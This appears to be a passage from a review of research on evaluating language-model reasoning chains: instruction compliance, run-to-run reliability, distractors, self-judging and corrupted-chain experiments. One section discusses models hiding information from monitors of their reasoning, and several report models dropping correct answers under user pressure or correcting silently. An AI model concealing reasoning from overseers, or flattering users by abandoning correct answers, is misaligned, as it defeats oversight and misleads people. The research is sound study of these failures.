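Responses that came after longer chains followed fewer rules. Difficulty could explain this, because harder problems tend to produce longer chains. The researchers therefore made a small model continue reasoning whenever it would have stopped, and found that compliance fell steadily as the chain grew. They suggest that a long chain puts too much text between the instruction and the response.

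To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues repeated the rules at the end of the chain. The share of Qwen3-32B's responses that followed every rule rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The result fits the explanation, but repeating the rules also emphasizes them, which could itself have improved compliance.

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' responses with and without a prompt to reason step by step before answering. On the IFEval benchmark, 13 of 14 models followed fewer rules when they reasoned. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%.

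The researchers also read the outputs in cases where reasoning had made a difference. Reasoning often helped models follow rules about format and unusual wording, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but neglected a simple rule, or added something helpful that broke one. For example, a model might add an English translation to a response meant to be entirely in another language.

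Unlike Fu and colleagues, Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between reasoning length and compliance. The tasks may explain the difference, since MathIF uses mathematics problems and IFEval mostly consists of short writing tasks. Length may matter only when a chain becomes very long.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) switched the reasoning mode on and off in five Qwen3 models without changing the prompts, because a prompt to reason step by step is an extra instruction that could affect the result. Reasoning lowered the share of IFEval prompts on which a model followed every rule by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from a pass to a fail or the reverse.

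Reasoning improved compliance with rules about counting and overall structure by 5.3 points, but lowered it by 8.5 points for rules about exact form, which a single stray punctuation mark can break. Much of this loss came from changes in response length. Among pairs of responses of similar length, the loss was only about 2 points.

Senthil Kumar chose these groups of rules after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split could have been a coincidence. But the same pattern appeared in all four models from another family, Hunyuan. Three of them followed more rules overall with reasoning, and the fourth showed no change. So the effect of reasoning depends on both the model and the type of rule.

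### Conflicting and overlooked constraints

Some requests are hard to follow because their parts conflict. Zhao and colleagues give the example of asking for a detailed technical explanation of quantum computing in no more than 200 words. A model can also overlook a rule that doesn't conflict with any other, such as putting the answer in quotation marks.

Their method looks for these problems before the model writes its final response. It generates 11 trial responses and estimates how much following rule A reduces compliance with rule B:

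cost = (usual compliance with B − compliance with B when A is followed) / usual compliance with B

Suppose 60% of all responses stay within 200 words, but only 30% of detailed ones do. The relative drop is (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.5. If the drop exceeds 0.3, the method treats the rules as conflicting, and a language model writes an extra instruction to reconcile them. For the quantum computing request, that instruction might be to use short sections with bullet points for the key details.

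By this measure, 27.3% of the constraints in three benchmarks were conflicting and 31.8% were isolated, with little measurable effect on one another. The researchers treat isolated constraints as likely to be overlooked, which is questionable because a model can easily follow two unrelated rules. Eleven responses is also a small sample for estimating such effects. Even so, the extra instructions reduced violations by 39% compared with ordinary prompting.

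In this study, step-by-step prompting raised compliance in all six models. GPT-4o, for example, followed 78.9% of IFEval's rules without it and 82.7% with it. Zhao and colleagues used different prompts and scoring from Li and colleagues, and the two groups' results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed widely even without step-by-step prompting, at 79.5% and 90.6%. In many models, the effect of reasoning is small enough that the choice of prompts and scoring could reverse it.

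### Whether compliance in the chain is desirable

Kwon and colleagues want models to follow reasoning instructions because this would make chains easier to audit and direct. A user could read the chain in their own language, and an engineer could ask for steps in a format that a program can check. A word limit would also keep costs down.

Privacy is another reason to want models to follow instructions about how they reason. A chain can repeat a password even when the user has forbidden it, and an attacker may be able to trick the model into revealing a hidden chain. In one test by Puerto and colleagues, Qwen3-14B kept private information out of nearly all its responses but only 12% of its chains. After the model was trained to follow instructions in its chains, that figure rose to 90%. The training examples contained no privacy instructions, so the skill carried over from other kinds of instruction.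 But the model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 45% to 28%.

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) argues instead that low compliance is reassuring, because a model that cannot easily control its reasoning is less able to hide signs of misbehavior from people who read it.

Van Deventer and colleagues compared how well twelve models followed instructions about their reasoning with how informative their chains were to a monitor. Models that were better at adding material or changing the style mostly had chains that were easier to monitor, but those that were better at leaving things out sometimes had chains that were harder to monitor.

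This suggests that the two views are compatible for many instructions. A model's ability to reason in Spanish or number its sentences is useful to the reader, and there is little sign that it makes the model's reasoning chains less informative. Similarly, a model's failure to write in capitals is weak evidence that it could not conceal anything.

The conflict is sharper for instructions to leave something out, because a model that can keep a password out of its reasoning chain could use the same ability to leave out a fact that an overseer needs to see. The evidence is still limited. Only two of the eight instructions in the study by Van Deventer and colleagues asked for an omission, and a correlation across twelve models does not show that one ability causes the other.

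## How results change with repetition, distraction and pressure

A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different chains and answers. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) therefore treats a benchmark score as one estimate of a random process. It ran several models and prompting methods 30 times each. The scores overlapped so much that comparing one run of each could reverse the ranking.

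### Average success and success on every attempt

If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will be right five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

An average over many questions also doesn't show whether failures are spread across all the questions or concentrated in a few. Suppose two models both average 90%. One has a 90% chance of getting each question right on any attempt, while the other always gets the same 90% of questions right and always fails the rest. Over five attempts, the first model will get about 59% of the questions right every time, and the second will get 90% right every time.

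*Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking tasks, estimates success on every attempt from eight recorded runs. If a model passed a task c times out of eight, the estimated chance of passing k new attempts in a row is the share of all groups of k runs that contain only passes:

(number of ways to choose k of the c passes) / (number of ways to choose k of the 8 runs)

If a model passes a task in six of eight attempts, the estimated chance that two attempts both pass is 15/28, or 54%. In one setting, a Gemini model passed 19 of the 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but passed none of them every time. A Claude Opus model passed only 17 at least once, but passed 6 of them all eight times.

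*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives results for newer models, also over eight runs:

| Model | Average success | Success in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |

Opus 5.5 passed 44% of the tasks all eight times, never passed 13%, and had mixed results on the remaining 43%. If it had had a 69% chance of passing each task, it would have passed only about 5% of them all eight times. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average, but only GLM-5.2 passed any tasks every time.

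*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a perfect record does not prove that a model will always succeed. A model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt will pass eight attempts out of eight 43% of the time.

These benchmarks score finished tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to reasoning chains. One valid chain shows that a model can reason validly about a question, but it is weak evidence of how often the model will do so.

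### Consistently wrong answers

Repetition exposes unsteady performance but not an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it in every one of 15 random samples, even if the wording varies. A majority vote over those samples would return the same wrong answer.

A model can also settle on a wrong answer very early in a chain. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) found this in some chains by cutting chains off partway, having the model finish each one many times, and measuring how often it reached the original answer. The method resembles the continuation labels used to train process reward models, except that the target is the model's own answer instead of the answer key. Correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones.

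A model can give consistent answers while its reasoning varies. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence of this in larger models, and *The Stability Trap* (2026) found it in judges whose verdicts were over 99% stable. If five runs agree on an answer, a grader who has checked one chain still doesn't know whether the other four are valid.

### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

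Repeating a question also cannot show how much the result depends on its wording. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested this with 60 graduate microeconomics problems and 38 models. Each problem was given with and without a passage that looked relevant but didn't change the correct answer or its derivation. In the question about Ana, a comparable addition might be that the shop also sells erasers in packs of four.

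Akimitsu tested each version with and without a request for an explanation and ran everything five times, which produced about 45,000 scored responses. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points overall, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

To find out what had gone wrong, a judge (Grok 4.3) compared the responses with worked solutions. When the prompt requested an explanation, the judge marked four things separately:

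- whether the final answer was correct
- whether the response contained an explanation
- whether the reasoning matched the worked solution
- whether the final answer followed from the reasoning shown, which the paper calls coherence

The fifth measure, consistency, starts at 1 and loses 0.2 each time the answer changes across the five runs.

| Measure, with an explanation requested | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
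|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| Correct reasoning | 0.579 | 0.459 |
| Explanation given | 0.932 | 0.924 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| Consistency | 0.878 | 0.869 |

The first two measures fell sharply, while the other three hardly changed. The models still wrote explanations, and their answers still mostly followed from those explanations, but more of the explanations were wrong. A scorer that checked only whether responses were complete and internally consistent would have missed nearly all of the decline.

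The judge saw only the response, not any hidden reasoning chain. GPT-5.5 often gave a bare answer even when asked to explain it, and Akimitsu counted this as incorrect reasoning. The share of responses with explanations barely changed, so bare answers cannot account for the drop. But a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so the marks do not prove that the models went wrong in the way they described.

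The 17 models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and the five with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Akimitsu also reports that models without a reasoning mode settled on one wrong answer, while reasoning models switched between answers. This effect is statistically clear but small. The passage caused about one extra change of answer in every 13 sets of five runs for reasoning models, and prevented about one in every 12 for the others.

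The passage lowered accuracy most on problems that the models had rated as easy. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the quarter rated easiest and 6.1 points in the quarter rated hardest. Part of this gap arises because a model cannot do worse on a problem it never solves, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest quarter.

One valid chain on a cleanly worded problem is weak evidence that the model would still reason validly if the problem included a distracting sentence. Running the model on both versions tests this directly, if the grader checks the steps against a solution.

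### Altered versions of familiar puzzles

The economics exam added a distraction without changing the correct answer. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) instead made small changes to 25 well-known puzzles so that the answers changed. A model that repeated the solution to the original puzzle would get the new version wrong.

In a classic puzzle, an ant sits at each corner of a triangle, picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The ants avoid a collision only if all three go the same way around, which happens in 2 of the 8 equally likely cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In an altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they cannot collide, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still answered 3/4.

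This example is not entirely fair, because nobody can randomly pick the clockwise direction. One model's response noted the odd wording and interpreted the phrase as picking a direction at random. In a clearer case, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of gunmen and a room of lions. In the familiar version, the lions have gone unfed for so long that they must be dead. In the altered version, they have gone unfed for three days, but a model's answer still described them as dead or too weak to be dangerous.

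The models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the 149 altered versions, human graders marked 59.7% of answers correct for OpenAI's o3, 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 29.5%. All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current ones perform.

The researchers also examined chains from five small open-weight models, splitting each step into a premise and a conclusion:

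| Category | Premise | Conclusion | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logically sound step | Right | Right | 46% to 51% |
| Deductive failure | Right | Wrong | 25% to 35% together with the next row |
| Compounded failure | Wrong | Wrong | |
| Fortuitous correctness | Wrong | Right | Under 6% |
| Declarative statement | Repeats a clue or earlier finding | None | 17% to 19% |

Fortuitous correctness means a false premise happens to lead to a true conclusion. The chain that misquotes the question as saying Ana bought "at least three more pens than notebooks" contains such a step, because it still arrives at 7 pens and 2 notebooks. A scorer that checked only each step's conclusion would pass this one.

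The share for this category is only a rough estimate. GPT-4o classified the steps and agreed with human annotators 71% of the time. It was also instructed to assume that the premise was true and judge whether the conclusion followed. Under that rule, a false conclusion correctly drawn from a false premise would also count as fortuitous correctness.

A model can repeat a memorized solution in every run, and the steps may all be valid for the original puzzle. Consistent answers and a high step score on a famous problem therefore don't show that the model worked out the solution. Running the model once on an altered version is more informative than running it many more times on the original.

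### Correct chains with changed answers

A user may also dispute a correct answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked each question once and then challenged the model eight times without new evidence. The challenges included "Are you sure?", a claim that most people disagreed, an appeal to expertise and a suggested wrong answer.

For each reply, the researchers recorded whether the reasoning reached the right answer and whether the response gave it. In one example, the correct answer to a question about the location of tonsil tissue was C. After a single "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B again concluded C in its reasoning but answered D. This chain is unfaithful in the sense used here, because the answer did not come from it.

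The researchers then looked at the first time each initially correct answer became wrong. They ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off, using 700 questions from each of two multiple-choice sets.

| Questions | Reasoning mode | Answers that became wrong | Reasoning still reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 67 | 34 (51%) |
| General knowledge | Off | 179 | 23 (13%) |
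| MMLU-Pro (14 academic fields) | On | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| MMLU-Pro (14 academic fields) | Off | 82 | 12 (15%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that a separate reasoning chain creates the gap between reasoning and answer. The percentages support this, but the counts show that reasoning also made the model harder to sway. On general knowledge, failures in which the reasoning no longer reached the right answer fell from 156 to 33, while failures in which it still did rose only from 23 to 34. The second kind therefore became a larger percentage of failures mostly because the first kind became rarer.

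There is little evidence from other models. On MMLU-Pro, the reasoning was still right in 53% of only 17 changed answers for gpt-oss-20b, and in 22% of only 9 for a Gemma model with its reasoning mode off.

Qwen3-32B itself identified each chain's conclusion. GPT-4o rechecked 100 of the cases where the chain was right but the answer was wrong. It agreed with Qwen3-32B in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed in one. Both models checked only which option each chain reached, so a "correct" chain in this study may still contain invalid steps.

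Having the model rewrite its answer to match the chain lowered accuracy on both sets. On general knowledge, 56% of the rewrites did harm and 13% corrected an error. The researchers suggest that a chain written under pressure mentions both the user's wrong option and the right one, and that the model often took the wrong one as its answer.

A model may change its answer when challenged, even if its reasoning chain stays correct, and a score from the first turn of a conversation does not measure this.

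### Models as judges of their own reasoning

Developers often have a model check its own work before a user sees it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models' judgments of their own reasoning matched what they had set out to write. In one test, a model had to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation without hinting that it was wrong. The same model then saw the question and response afresh and judged whether the answer was right and the reasoning wrong.

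Guessing between yes and no would produce agreement half the time, so the researchers rescaled the results so that, as with kappa, 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)

| What the model had to write | Observed agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right reasoning | 83% | 0.66 |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 79% | 0.58 |
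| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 90% | 0.79 |
| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | 46% | −0.08 |

Models usually recognized their deliberate errors, but on incomplete reasoning their verdicts matched the assignment no more often than guesses would have.

Disagreement does not show whether the model overlooked a flaw as judge or wrote sound reasoning when asked for a flawed version. For example, the prompt for incomplete reasoning uses the question of which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime. Its sample incomplete explanation is that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3. Yet that fact rules out the other three options and proves that 11 is prime, because any composite number up to 11 is divisible by 2 or 3. A judge could reasonably call this explanation complete, but the test would count that verdict as a disagreement.

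When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times, an average of 92.3% of runs matched the most common result, so asking the same model again would seldom have changed its verdict. When a chain comes from a single run, approval by the model that wrote it adds little assurance, especially about missing steps. A different judge or a reference solution is a better check.

High agreement is not a sign of reliability either. Models that agreed with themselves more across all 12 tests tended to repeat more of the medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after adjusting for the models' scores on medical exam questions. Within a single model, however, greater agreement about a medical concept did not predict more mistakes involving it. With so few models, some other difference between them could explain the link.

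## What happens when a model is given faulty reasoning

Researchers have also given models faulty reasoning directly, in two kinds of experiment that are easy to confuse:

- The prompt contains badly reasoned solutions to other problems, followed by a new question. The model then writes its own chain. This tests what a model learns from examples.
- The model receives bad reasoning about the current question, often presented as its own, and has to continue or give an answer. This tests how much the answer depends on the steps before it.

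If the question is about Ana's pens and notebooks, a faulty example might be a bad solution to a problem about chocolates. A faulty chain might contain the false claim that buying two notebooks leaves Ana with 24 pounds.

### Faulty examples in the prompt

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether the worked solutions then common in prompts had to contain valid reasoning. In one of their eight arithmetic examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the problem is to find how many remain. The table shows versions of the solution to this problem, with the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K questions when all eight examples had the same kind of fault.

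| Examples | Solution for Leah's chocolates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 39 | 15.4% |
| Valid chain | 32 + 42 = 74 in total, and 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5% |
| Invalid chain | The sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah; 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5% |
| Order destroyed | After eating 74, they had 32 left; Leah started with 39 and her sister with 35; the total was 42, so the answer is 39 | 23.1% |
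| Relevance destroyed | Patricia's hair is 29 inches long and must reach 19 + 31 = 50, so it has to grow 21 inches | 11.0% |

The 6 in the invalid chain comes from nowhere, yet invalid examples kept about 73% of the improvement that valid ones brought.

When the model got the right answer after reading invalid examples, its own chain was almost always valid, so the result does not show that a model can reason badly and still do well. Its wrong answers came from the same kinds of mistake as with valid examples, such as a missing step or a misunderstood question. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had largely learned to reason about such problems in training. The examples mainly prompted it to write steps, keep them in order and stay on the subject.

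The model did copy some other faults. When the reasoning in the examples was irrelevant to their questions, the model went off topic in 15 of the 20 chains the researchers read, and many chains drifted to common subjects such as cats and dogs. But these examples also ended in wrong answers, which may have lowered accuracy further. When the researchers changed only the wording, so that the example chain was about hair but kept Leah's numbers and the answer 39, accuracy was 32.8%. Seven of the eight invalid examples also ended with the right answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about examples with wrong answers.

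Models with more relevant training depended less on the examples. The later text-davinci-003 scored 54.5% with valid chains and 51.5% with invalid ones. Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on worked arithmetic solutions, scored between 63.8% and 65.8% with every version that included a chain, even the irrelevant ones.

Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen for their difficulty. They could afford to test only one model, OpenAI's Codex. One of their invalid examples uses the false rule that English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" becomes "not True". A second use of the same rule cancels the error. On average, Codex did almost as well with invalid examples as with valid ones, and better than with examples that gave only answers.

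They also found mistakes in the example solutions that earlier researchers had published for at least three of these tasks. One solution multiplied −61 by −3 and got 123, which is the product of −41 and −3. Some of the evidence that valid examples help therefore came from examples with mistakes in them.

More faulty examples can lower accuracy further. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division in solutions to GSM8K problems, but left the final answers correct. Four or five such examples made little difference, but 40 roughly halved accuracy. The faults followed a fixed rule, which a model may pick up more easily than the improvised errors in the example about Leah.

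Incorrect explanations can even help a model when they are labeled as incorrect. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, showed GPT-3.5-Turbo a correct and an incorrect explanation for each example and marked which was which. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.2% to 79.0%.

These results may not carry over to reasoning models, which can do worse even with good examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five small and medium-sized reasoning models high-quality solutions to similar problems. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. In one case, a model changed a rule against choosing three chairs in a row into a rule against choosing two. With these models, valid examples no longer improve accuracy, so researchers cannot measure how much of the improvement remains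 when the examples are invalid.

### Copying the answer line

Researchers often test whether a model relies on the steps of a chain about the current question by corrupting some of them and measuring how far accuracy falls. But Garcia (2026) points out in *The Last Word Often Wins* that chains in benchmarks such as GSM8K often end with a line like "The answer is 39", which a model can copy without using the steps.

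To separate the effect of the steps from that of the answer line, Garcia paired sound or corrupted steps with a right or wrong answer line. The corrupted steps had altered numbers and operations. In the problem about Leah's chocolates, for example, one pairing would be the sound steps ending in 39, followed by "The answer is 41". Garcia then gave two small models the question and the chain and had them answer.

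| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B correct | Qwen3-8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Sound | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Accuracy depended mostly on the answer line. Changing it from right to wrong lowered accuracy by at least 60 points, regardless of the quality of the steps. But when the line was wrong, sound steps still raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and about 31 in the larger.

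Garcia then corrupted one third of the chain at a time, with and without the answer line. The results for Qwen 2.5-3B were:

| Part corrupted | Accuracy with answer line | Accuracy without answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

In the results with the answer line, most of the drop from corrupting the last steps came from corrupting the answer line itself. These results can therefore overstate how much the model depends on its last steps. They may also understate how much it depends on its early steps, because an intact answer line could hide the effect of corrupting them.

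The experiment followed the method of Lanham and colleagues (2023), but with different models and data. It shows that earlier corruption studies may have measured copying, but it does not show that all of them did.

Larger models were less likely to copy a wrong answer. When the steps were sound but the answer line was wrong, Qwen 2.5 gave the wrong answer 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The largest models of late 2026 may therefore be much less prone to this error, but Garcia did not test any of them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on another model's reasoning chains, still followed the wrong answer line 98% of the time.

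Copying may also be a reasonable way to do the task, since a model given a finished solution and asked for the answer could interpret the task as finding the answer in the text. The position of the wrong answer made a large difference. When Garcia moved it from the end of the chain to a heading before the question, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed it only 2% of the time.

Garcia recommends three controls for corruption studies:

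- Check that the model does much better with the chain than with the question alone.
- Report where the chain states the final answer.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

Repeating the test without the answer line then shows how much of the effect came from copying.

### Errors with no answer to copy

The confound undermines claims about which steps matter most in chains that state an answer, but it does not show that the steps are useless while a model is writing them. Garcia also stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own chain and asked for an answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the full chain. If its answers had been fixed before it started writing, the early figures should have been much higher.

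In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one reasoning step and deleted everything after it, so the model had to continue from the changed step without seeing the original answer line. They used only questions the model had previously answered correctly, and recorded how often it now got them wrong.

When researchers changed a number or an operation in the written reasoning for GSM8K problems, Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials. Similar changes on harder arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of trials. The changes did not state a final answer, so the model is unlikely to have simply copied one. It could probably redo an easy calculation from the question but had to rely on the written steps for a long one.

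The study's results on a wider range of BIG-Bench Hard tasks are less clear. The model gave a wrong answer in 40.9% of trials, but many of the changes were to words, and some stated a wrong answer outright. The scoring was also unreliable. In a random sample, human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the study's own labels.

Errors near the beginning did more harm than later ones. Across all the tasks, 33.5% of changes a quarter of the way through the chain led to a wrong answer, compared with 22.5% of changes three quarters of the way through. The corruption test with an answer line had instead suggested that the end of the chain matters most. An early error leaves more steps that can build on it, though the types of problem also affected the comparison.

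DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason, was harder to mislead. It gave a wrong answer in 5.1% of trials on GSM8K and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. But Jia and Mu changed steps in the model's response, not in the reasoning chain that came before it, so the experiment does not show how the model would treat an error in that chain.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a useful control for checking whether a model repaired an error in the chain or ignored the chain. The researchers hide the question before the model gives its final answer, so a model that had ignored the chain would have nothing to work from.

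### Planted arguments for a wrong answer

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested how reasoning models respond to a whole argument for a wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for each of 7,186 problems in seven fields, including mathematics, code and law. The researchers put the argument at the start of the tested model's own reasoning and let the model continue reasoning from there. They compared the result with what the model had written without the argument.

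They called the model faithful on a problem only if it met three conditions:

- Without the planted argument, its reasoning and answer supported the same conclusion.
- With the planted argument, they also did so, unless the model identified a flaw before changing course.
- The planted argument changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

By this standard, 49.7% of the results from 12 open-weight models were unfaithful. This figure does not mean that half of the models' ordinary chains misrepresent how they reached their answers. Suppose a model first worked out that Ana bought 7 pens and 2 notebooks. The researchers then plant an argument for 2 pens and 5 notebooks. The published formula would classify three possible reactions as follows:

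| Reaction to the planted argument | Classification |
|---|---|
| Accepts it and answers 2 pens and 5 notebooks | Faithful |
| Answers 7 pens and 2 notebooks without explaining the change | Unfaithful |
| Points out that Ana bought more pens than notebooks, then answers 7 pens and 2 notebooks | Unfaithful |

The middle row is a silent correction, which leaves the reader with an invalid argument and a right answer that does not follow from it. The last row is what most users would want, but it fails the third condition because the model ends with the conclusion it had reached before. The paper presents one case of self-correction as faithful, but such a case can satisfy the formula only if the model's reasoning or answer reaches a new conclusion.

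Models were faithful in 70.2% of legal cases but only 28.1% of mathematics problems and 24.2% of coding problems. Han and colleagues suggest that models make more silent corrections in strict subjects because they have to fix errors there. But more than half of the failures in mathematics and code came from the third condition, so some of the low scores may reflect models that recognized a bad argument and rejected it.

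The same problem affects a comparison of training methods. Adding reinforcement learning to a version of MiMo-7B that had learned by imitation lowered its score from 60.1% to 46.3%. Han and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers can make a model less faithful. But the third condition accounted for 69% of the model's failures after reinforcement learning, so it may also have become harder to mislead.

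The answer-copying problem applies here too, because each planted argument points to one particular wrong answer. If a model adopts that answer, it may have followed the argument or copied the conclusion. Silent corrections are stronger evidence of a gap between reasoning and answer, because the model gave a different answer from the one the argument supported and did not explain why.

A model that resists planted text is not always reasoning well. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave three models correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The models sometimes disregarded the solutions, kept reasoning and reached wrong answers.

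Han and colleagues could not run the same test on closed models because outsiders cannot edit those models' reasoning. Instead, they put the flawed mathematical arguments in an earlier turn of the conversation and asked the models to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 13.3%. However, GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as the user's and criticized it, which was sensible but does not show how it would handle an error in its own reasoning chain.

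## Chains from models trained on valid and on faulty reasoning

Editing a chain shows how a trained model reacts to inserted errors. Researchers can also control the reasoning a model learns from. They train a small model on problems whose chains a program can check, then see whether its correct answers come with valid chains. They can also train a second model on faulty chains and compare the two.

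### A word problem that a program can check

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from September, uses iGSM, a synthetic set of word problems in the style of grade school arithmetic. The program that writes each problem also records which quantities depend on which. One example gives these facts:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
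- Each salt marsh has three more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts, so 39 becomes 16. The reference chain is:

1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18
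2. Manatees per salt marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16
5. Organs per salt marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14

The quantities in steps 4 and 5 don't appear in the problem. A model has to infer that a manatee's organs are its ilea and salivary glands, and ignore the walruses.

A program reads the chain and makes four checks:

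- The chain defines every name before using it.
- Each step uses exactly the inputs that the problem prescribes.
- The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
- The chain ends with the quantity in the question.

If step 4 were m = A + w, it would fail the second check, which the paper calls the dependency check. The result would be the same, because A and Q are both 21, but one counts manatees and the other organs.

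The paper calls a chain valid if it passes all four checks, but none of them covers the operation that combines the inputs. If a model multiplied 21 by 18 in step 4 instead of adding them, it would get 10, and its chain would still pass, even though its answer, 3, would be wrong. In a real example about the bones in an anteater enclosure, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. Its chain passed, but it gave 22 bones instead of 20.

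### Right answers with invalid chains

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The training problems needed up to 15 operations (the Salt Marsh problem needs five), and every training chain was valid. The researchers then tested the main model on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, some harder than any in training.

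| Operations needed | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid chain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At the hardest level, 750 right answers came with invalid chains. These had the following faults:

- The program could not parse 352 of them.
- Another 14 misused a name, for example by using it before defining it.
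- In 377, a step used the wrong inputs.
- The other 7 did not match the problem in some other way, mostly by defining a quantity that it does not contain.

The last two groups make up 51% of the total. Their names and arithmetic are in order, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to find the fault.

Most of the right answers that followed a wrong input were lucky. In 234 of the 377 chains, the wrong input had the same value as the right one or led to the same result. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. For example, one model used the wrong number of cells but multiplied it by the number of mitral valves in a cheetah, which was zero in that problem. Such luck is common when there are only 23 possible values and multiplying by zero always gives zero. The 31.6% would probably be lower with ordinary numbers.

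A valid chain was still good evidence of a right answer. At the hardest level, the answer was right after 94% of valid chains and 32% of invalid ones. However, a right answer no longer reliably indicated a valid chain.

A second training run and another twice as long gave similar shares of valid chains. None of the runs matched the results of Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM and reported a right answer with a valid chain for 76.8% of the hardest problems, compared with 39.7% for the main model here. A better-trained model of the same size might therefore produce fewer invalid chains.

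### Chains from other problems and scrambled chains

Puduppully and colleagues then trained models on faulty chains that always ended with the right answer. Some models learned from chains that belonged to unrelated problems. For others, the researchers shuffled all the tokens in the first part of each chain and left the remaining sentences intact. Another model learned to answer without a chain.

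| Training chains | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
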